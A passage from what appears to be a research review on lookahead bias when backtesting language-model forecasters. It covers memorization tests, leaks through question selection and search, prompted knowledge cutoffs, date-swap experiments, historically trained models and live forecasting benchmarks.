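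The value is near 1 when the model gives a direction and near 0 when it does not report remembering one. On 28 July 2020, the photography company Kodak announced a large government loan to make drug ingredients, and its shares rose by as much as 318% the next day. Given only the company and the date of the rise, the model assigned "up" a probability of about 0.9999.

The second step compares this propensity with the accuracy of real forecasts, in which the model reads a news headline and predicts the next day's return. The researchers fit

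return = a + b × forecast + c × propensity + d × (forecast × propensity)

If d is positive, the forecasts work better for the companies and dates the model seems to remember. Before the cutoff, a one-step improvement in the model's forecast was associated with a 0.21% higher return the next day. This effect was about a third larger when the propensity was one standard deviation higher. In a second application, the model used transcripts of company earnings calls to predict investment two quarters later, and the effect grew by about 12%.

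A positive d could have a cause other than memory, since the days a model remembers best may also have the most informative headlines. But only memory can explain why P(up) − P(down), which the model produces without seeing any headline, predicted returns by itself, with an effect 3.5 standard errors from zero.

After December 2023, the model's declared cutoff, the propensity fell almost to zero and d was no longer significant. Gao and colleagues treat this as confirmation, but the drop may be due entirely to Llama 3.3's refusals. And if the propensity is almost always zero, it varies too little for the regression to detect its effect. For this reason, Jia reports no result for a similar regression when the propensity hardly varies. A significant positive d is therefore a reason to distrust a backtest, but a backtest can be unreliable without one.

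### Leaks that remain when the cutoff is right

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* describes how a backtest's choice of questions can reveal outcomes even to a model with no training data from after the test's starting date. In 2021, someone might have asked whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a backtest run in 2025 with only resolved questions can include this one only if the answer is "no". A model can infer this answer without forecasting if it has the test's date.

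In one dataset of questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, *Pitfalls* found that at least 3.8% required no forecasting because the events had resolved early. In another, with questions that resolved by August 2024, at least 10% were trivial for the same reason. Researchers often score forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower scores are better. If a model scores 0.20 on real questions and 0 on the trivial 10%, its overall score improves to 0.18 without any better forecasting. To prevent this, researchers should keep only questions for which they could have confirmed every possible answer by the test date.

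Questions that researchers write from news reports after the event can also give away the answer, as the one about the apple juice recall does. *Pitfalls* estimates that more than 90% of the questions in Dai and colleagues' set are too specific for anyone to have asked beforehand, but calls this judgment subjective.

Search is another source of leaks. Many forecasting systems look up news, so a backtest has to limit them to pages from before the starting date. Search engines apply such limits unreliably, because sites update pages without changing the date and add new links and comments around old articles. A search limited to January–September 2024 returned a page dated 14 January that mentioned Nihon Hidankyo's Nobel Peace Prize, which the Nobel committee did not announce until October.

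The order of search results can also reveal later events. A search for "wuhan" limited to dates before December 2018 put the city's virology institute near the top, although the institute became widely known only during the COVID-19 pandemic. Even if the pages are old, the search engine's ranking reflects later interest. The evidence for search leaks consists of examples like these, so it does not show how often leaks affect a backtest.

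Filtering out pages that mention later events helps only partly. Some of these pages get through, and the filter may also remove a page whose original version would have misled the forecaster, which makes the forecaster look better than it is. A fixed archive of dated pages with a simple keyword search is safer, though it may find fewer useful pages. Revisions to economic data can also leak later information. *Pitfalls* notes that the energy company Enron drastically revised its 1998–2001 earnings in 2002, and many databases no longer show the original figures.

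### Telling a model to forget

The cheapest remedy is a prompted cutoff, an instruction to answer as if the model's knowledge ended on an earlier date. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tested it with three kinds of questions:

- 675 factual questions, such as who is the US president, with the cutoff set to 2022
- 303 questions about words with new meanings, such as "TikTok" with a cutoff around 2010
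- 689 counterfactual questions, such as when Tokyo will host the Olympics, with a cutoff of 2018

The right answer to the last example is 2020, because nobody in 2018 could have known that the pandemic would delay the games by a year. Across three models, the instruction worked on about 82.5% of the factual questions and 70.0% of the word meanings, but only 19.2% of the counterfactual questions. Forecasting is most like the counterfactual questions, because a later event can influence a forecast even if it isn't in the question.

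A model passes the factual and counterfactual questions by switching from one of two answers to the other. It can do this by remembering the later fact and avoiding it, so passing doesn't show that it has set the knowledge aside. For example, FinDendro's dated prompts almost eliminated GPT-5's claims to know the outcomes but hardly changed its accuracy.

Better-worded prompts help models keep to the cutoff. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) had models first restate the cutoff in a short sentence and then recall relevant facts from before it. This raised GPT-4o's success on counterfactual questions from 50.5% with the plain instruction to 66.4%, under a strict measure that counts only the correct answer. Asking it to think step by step lowered its success to 25.1%, perhaps because its reasoning brought up later events.

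That last result seems to conflict with the earlier study, in which the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI o3 did much better than ordinary models on counterfactual questions. But a model trained to reason may use its reasoning to keep to the cutoff, while GPT-4o had only an added line in its prompt. Success rates also depend heavily on which questions the researchers keep. With the same instruction and the original, looser measure, GPT-4o succeeded on 14% of counterfactual questions in the first study and 57% in the second. Much of the difference is probably because Asai and colleagues kept only questions that every model answered correctly without a cutoff.

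They also asked Llama 3.3 whether each of 900 historical events had ever occurred, with cutoffs from zero to nine years before the event. The plain instruction worked 67% to 75% of the time, and the two recall steps together worked 89% to 91% of the time. But the correct answer was always "No", so a prompt that just made the model say "No" more often would also have raised the score.

*ExAnte* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that tests only outcomes a model can recall when the prompt has no cutoff. In the share-price questions, the model must give a price one year after the stated date, and an answer within 3% of the real price counts as a leak. In the event questions, it must give the exact date of a surprise, such as a disaster, that happened a week, a month or a year after the stated date. The table shows the leak rate before and after the researchers added an instruction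 not to use later information.

| Model | Share prices | Events a week later | Events a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87% → 7% | 67% → 38% | 12% → 4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87% → 44% | 60% → 27% | 28% → 2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 36% → 6% | 97% → 98% | 86% → 72% |

The instruction seems to prevent leaks very well in GPT-4o's share price forecasts, but the forecasts became much worse. Their average distance from human analysts' forecasts rose from about $72 to $491. A model can avoid leaks by giving absurd prices, and a backtest based on those prices would not measure its skill.

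Leaks were most common for events just after the stated date, the period that many short-term forecasts cover. When Liu and colleagues asked for notable research papers from before a given date, the instruction didn't help GPT-4o, and no prompt brought any model's leak rate below 38%. Some event results may be slightly off. One sample question sets the date to 28 January 2012 and asks about the wreck of the cruise ship Costa Concordia, which happened two weeks earlier, so a correct answer would not be a leak.

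### Changing the date in the prompt

Eliseev and Seleznev test whether a model obeys a cutoff without needing to know what it remembers. In one of their prompts, the date is 15 May 2005. The model gets the current US interest rate, growth and inflation, and must forecast the interest rate a year ahead without using any other knowledge from after May 2002. A second prompt gives the same figures and cutoff but moves the date to February 2030. If the model uses only what the instructions allow, both prompts should produce the same range of forecasts.

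The researchers ran this test for 80 quarters from 2005 to 2025, with 100 forecasts per prompt. Kimi K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1 all failed it for interest rates, inflation and growth. The differences were largest around the financial crisis and the pandemic. With the figures from November 2008, all three models gave lower forecasts when the prompt included the real date, mostly because they interpreted the figures as the start of a recession. When the prompt gave the same figures with a date in 2030, they put more emphasis on the risk of inflation.

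A failure shows that the date affects the forecasts, but the cause might not be knowledge from after the cutoff. The model might just treat some years differently. The researchers checked this by setting the cutoff close to the models' release and moving the current date as far as 2035. The forecasts mostly changed much less than they had between the real and false dates, though some of Qwen3's growth forecasts varied with the season. A model with later knowledge could also pass the test if that knowledge affected both forecasts equally.

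This first test is also stricter than a normal backtest, because the prompt forbids the model to use anything after 2005, while a real forecaster in November 2008 knew about the banking crisis. A second version sets the cutoff at the real forecast date, and all three models failed that too. In one case, Qwen3 was forecasting from August 2008 but referred to the sharp fall in oil prices later that year, which is clear evidence of lookahead.

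The second version can also detect what Eliseev and Seleznev call context bias. A model trained on text about 2021 can draw on that year's policies, speeches and medical news when it forecasts from a date in 2021, even if it uses nothing from later. It has no such background when it forecasts from a date after its training data ends. A backtest can therefore overstate how well the model will forecast in future, even if no outcome has leaked. Giving the model current news reduces this bias.

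Jia's HindsightBench separates the effect of the date from the effect of the data. A model reads a month of US economic data and makes eight predictions, each with a direction. Jia measures how much more often the model is bearish (expects a fall) in 11 crisis months than in 36 calm months, both when the model is shown the date and when it isn't. If the gap is 40 points with the date and 20 without it, the date accounts for 20 of the 40 points.

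The date had a significant effect in all six of the models from 2026, four of the five from 2025, and none of the three from 2024 for which Jia could measure it. He also shifted the dates on real data by five and a half years. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the bearish gap was 49.5 points larger when he sorted its predictions by the false dates than by the true ones. The model was relying more on its memory of the period named in the prompt than on the figures it was given.

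Removing the date may not be enough. For GPT-5.4 mini, other clues to the period accounted for 57% of the total effect. The result also depends on how the model runs. For one Qwen model, the date's effect fell from 19.3 points to 5.6 at a higher numerical precision. The test needs only ordinary access to a model and cost $19 to $30 for two mid-priced ones. But it can't distinguish lookahead from context. A forecaster in September 2008, for example, had good reasons to be pessimistic without knowing what would happen next.

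### Models trained only on older text

Training a new model only on text from before a given date excludes later knowledge, rather than relying on an instruction to ignore it. Finance researchers have built families of such models, including ChronoGPT and DatedGPT. According to *A Language Model from 1913*, these families include a separate model for each yearly cutoff between 2000 and 2024. The models are trained on about 100 billion tokens per year, and the largest has four billion weights. Eliseev and Seleznev note that such models are several orders of magnitude smaller than current ones.

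*A Language Model from 1913* presents TypewriterLM, a model with about seven billion weights, trained on 54 billion tokens of English text from 1700 to 1913. In one of two checks of its cutoff, the researchers measured how well it predicted descriptions of 2,344 historical events. Its predictions got worse for events around and after 1913, while those of Llama 3.1 8B, which was trained on text about the whole period, stayed about the same.

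Second, they asked what each event was and when it happened. The table shows the share of answers that gave the right year and other correct details. The figures in brackets show the share that gave correct details regardless of the year.

| Model | Events before the cutoff | Events after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM, larger instruction set | 6.2% (20.3%) | 0.1% (0.6%) |
| Talkie-1930, 13 billion weights | 34.5% (53.3%) | 0.0% (0.9%) |
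| GPT-1900, 3 billion weights | 5.6% (13.5%) | 0.0% (0.2%) |

Low rates after the cutoff are less reassuring for models that recall so little from before it. TypewriterLM's rates after 1913 are about 1% to 3% of its earlier rates, as one would expect if its training data covered 1% to 3% of later events as thoroughly as it covered earlier ones. At least some later text did get into the training data. The researchers traced answers about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 to journals and other series that the library had dated by their first volume.

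Post-training can add later knowledge too, because developers usually use modern models to write or judge the example answers. For TypewriterLM, the researchers accepted an answer only if its words came from a passage written before 1913, apart from a short list of words such as "the" and "this".

Historical models are also much less capable than modern ones. On HellaSwag, a four-option test of common sense, TypewriterLM scored 36%, compared with 66% for the modern Qwen3-4B. Part of this gap comes from the modern English of the questions. Rewriting suitable questions in the style of the 1800s shrank the gap from 30 points to 14. The rest is probably mostly because TypewriterLM was trained on less text, since it has more weights than Qwen3-4B.

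A poor forecast from such a model may therefore show only that the model is weak. These models are more useful as controls, or for studying how people wrote and thought at the time, than for estimating how well a current model forecasts.

### Forecasting events that have not happened yet

If an event is still undecided, neither the model's weights nor search results can contain its outcome. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) uses such events to test nowcasts, which are estimates of an economic indicator made shortly before its official release.

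Real-time forecasts can differ sharply in accuracy from a backtest. In *ChatMacro*, Alam, Boyle and colleagues (2026) collected ChatGPT's forecasts of US inflation in real time and found them largely inaccurate and out of date, whereas its simulated past forecasts had been about as accurate as existing benchmarks. Lookahead could explain the difference, but the out-of-date forecasts also suggest context bias, meaning that the model lacked the recent background it had for earlier years.

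Live tests also have weaknesses. A model with search can copy the odds from a prediction market, so matching human forecasters may take no skill. A small set of related questions can also reward gambling. If many of the questions depend on a close election, a model that bets everything on one candidate has an even chance of beating a more careful forecaster. To avoid this, researchers need to ask about many unrelated events, which takes time.

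One compromise is to compare a model's scores before and after the cutoff. *HouseholdBench* (Huang, Ferreras Garrucho and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 32 tasks from six US household surveys, such as predicting a family's spending from its past spending and the state of the economy. On numerical tasks, the best model, Claude Fable 5.1, had an error 12.2% lower than a forecast of no change. The researchers set aside all data released after 16 February 2026 and found no large, systematic change in the models' scores on these tasks.

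They suggest that the training data is unlikely to contain individual households' answers. This is plausible because a family's grocery spending, unlike Kodak's share price, gets no news coverage. The prompts also describe current economic conditions, which should reduce context bias. A backtest may therefore be safer for obscure outcomes than for famous ones.

The February date is too early for some of the strongest models. Huang and colleagues say it comes after the cutoffs of most of the models, but GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 have declared cutoffs between April and June 2026. These three may have trained on some of the "post-cutoff" data, so a steady score from them is weaker evidence. A clean comparison of all 13 models would need survey data released after 3 September 2026, when Astra, the newest of them, came out.
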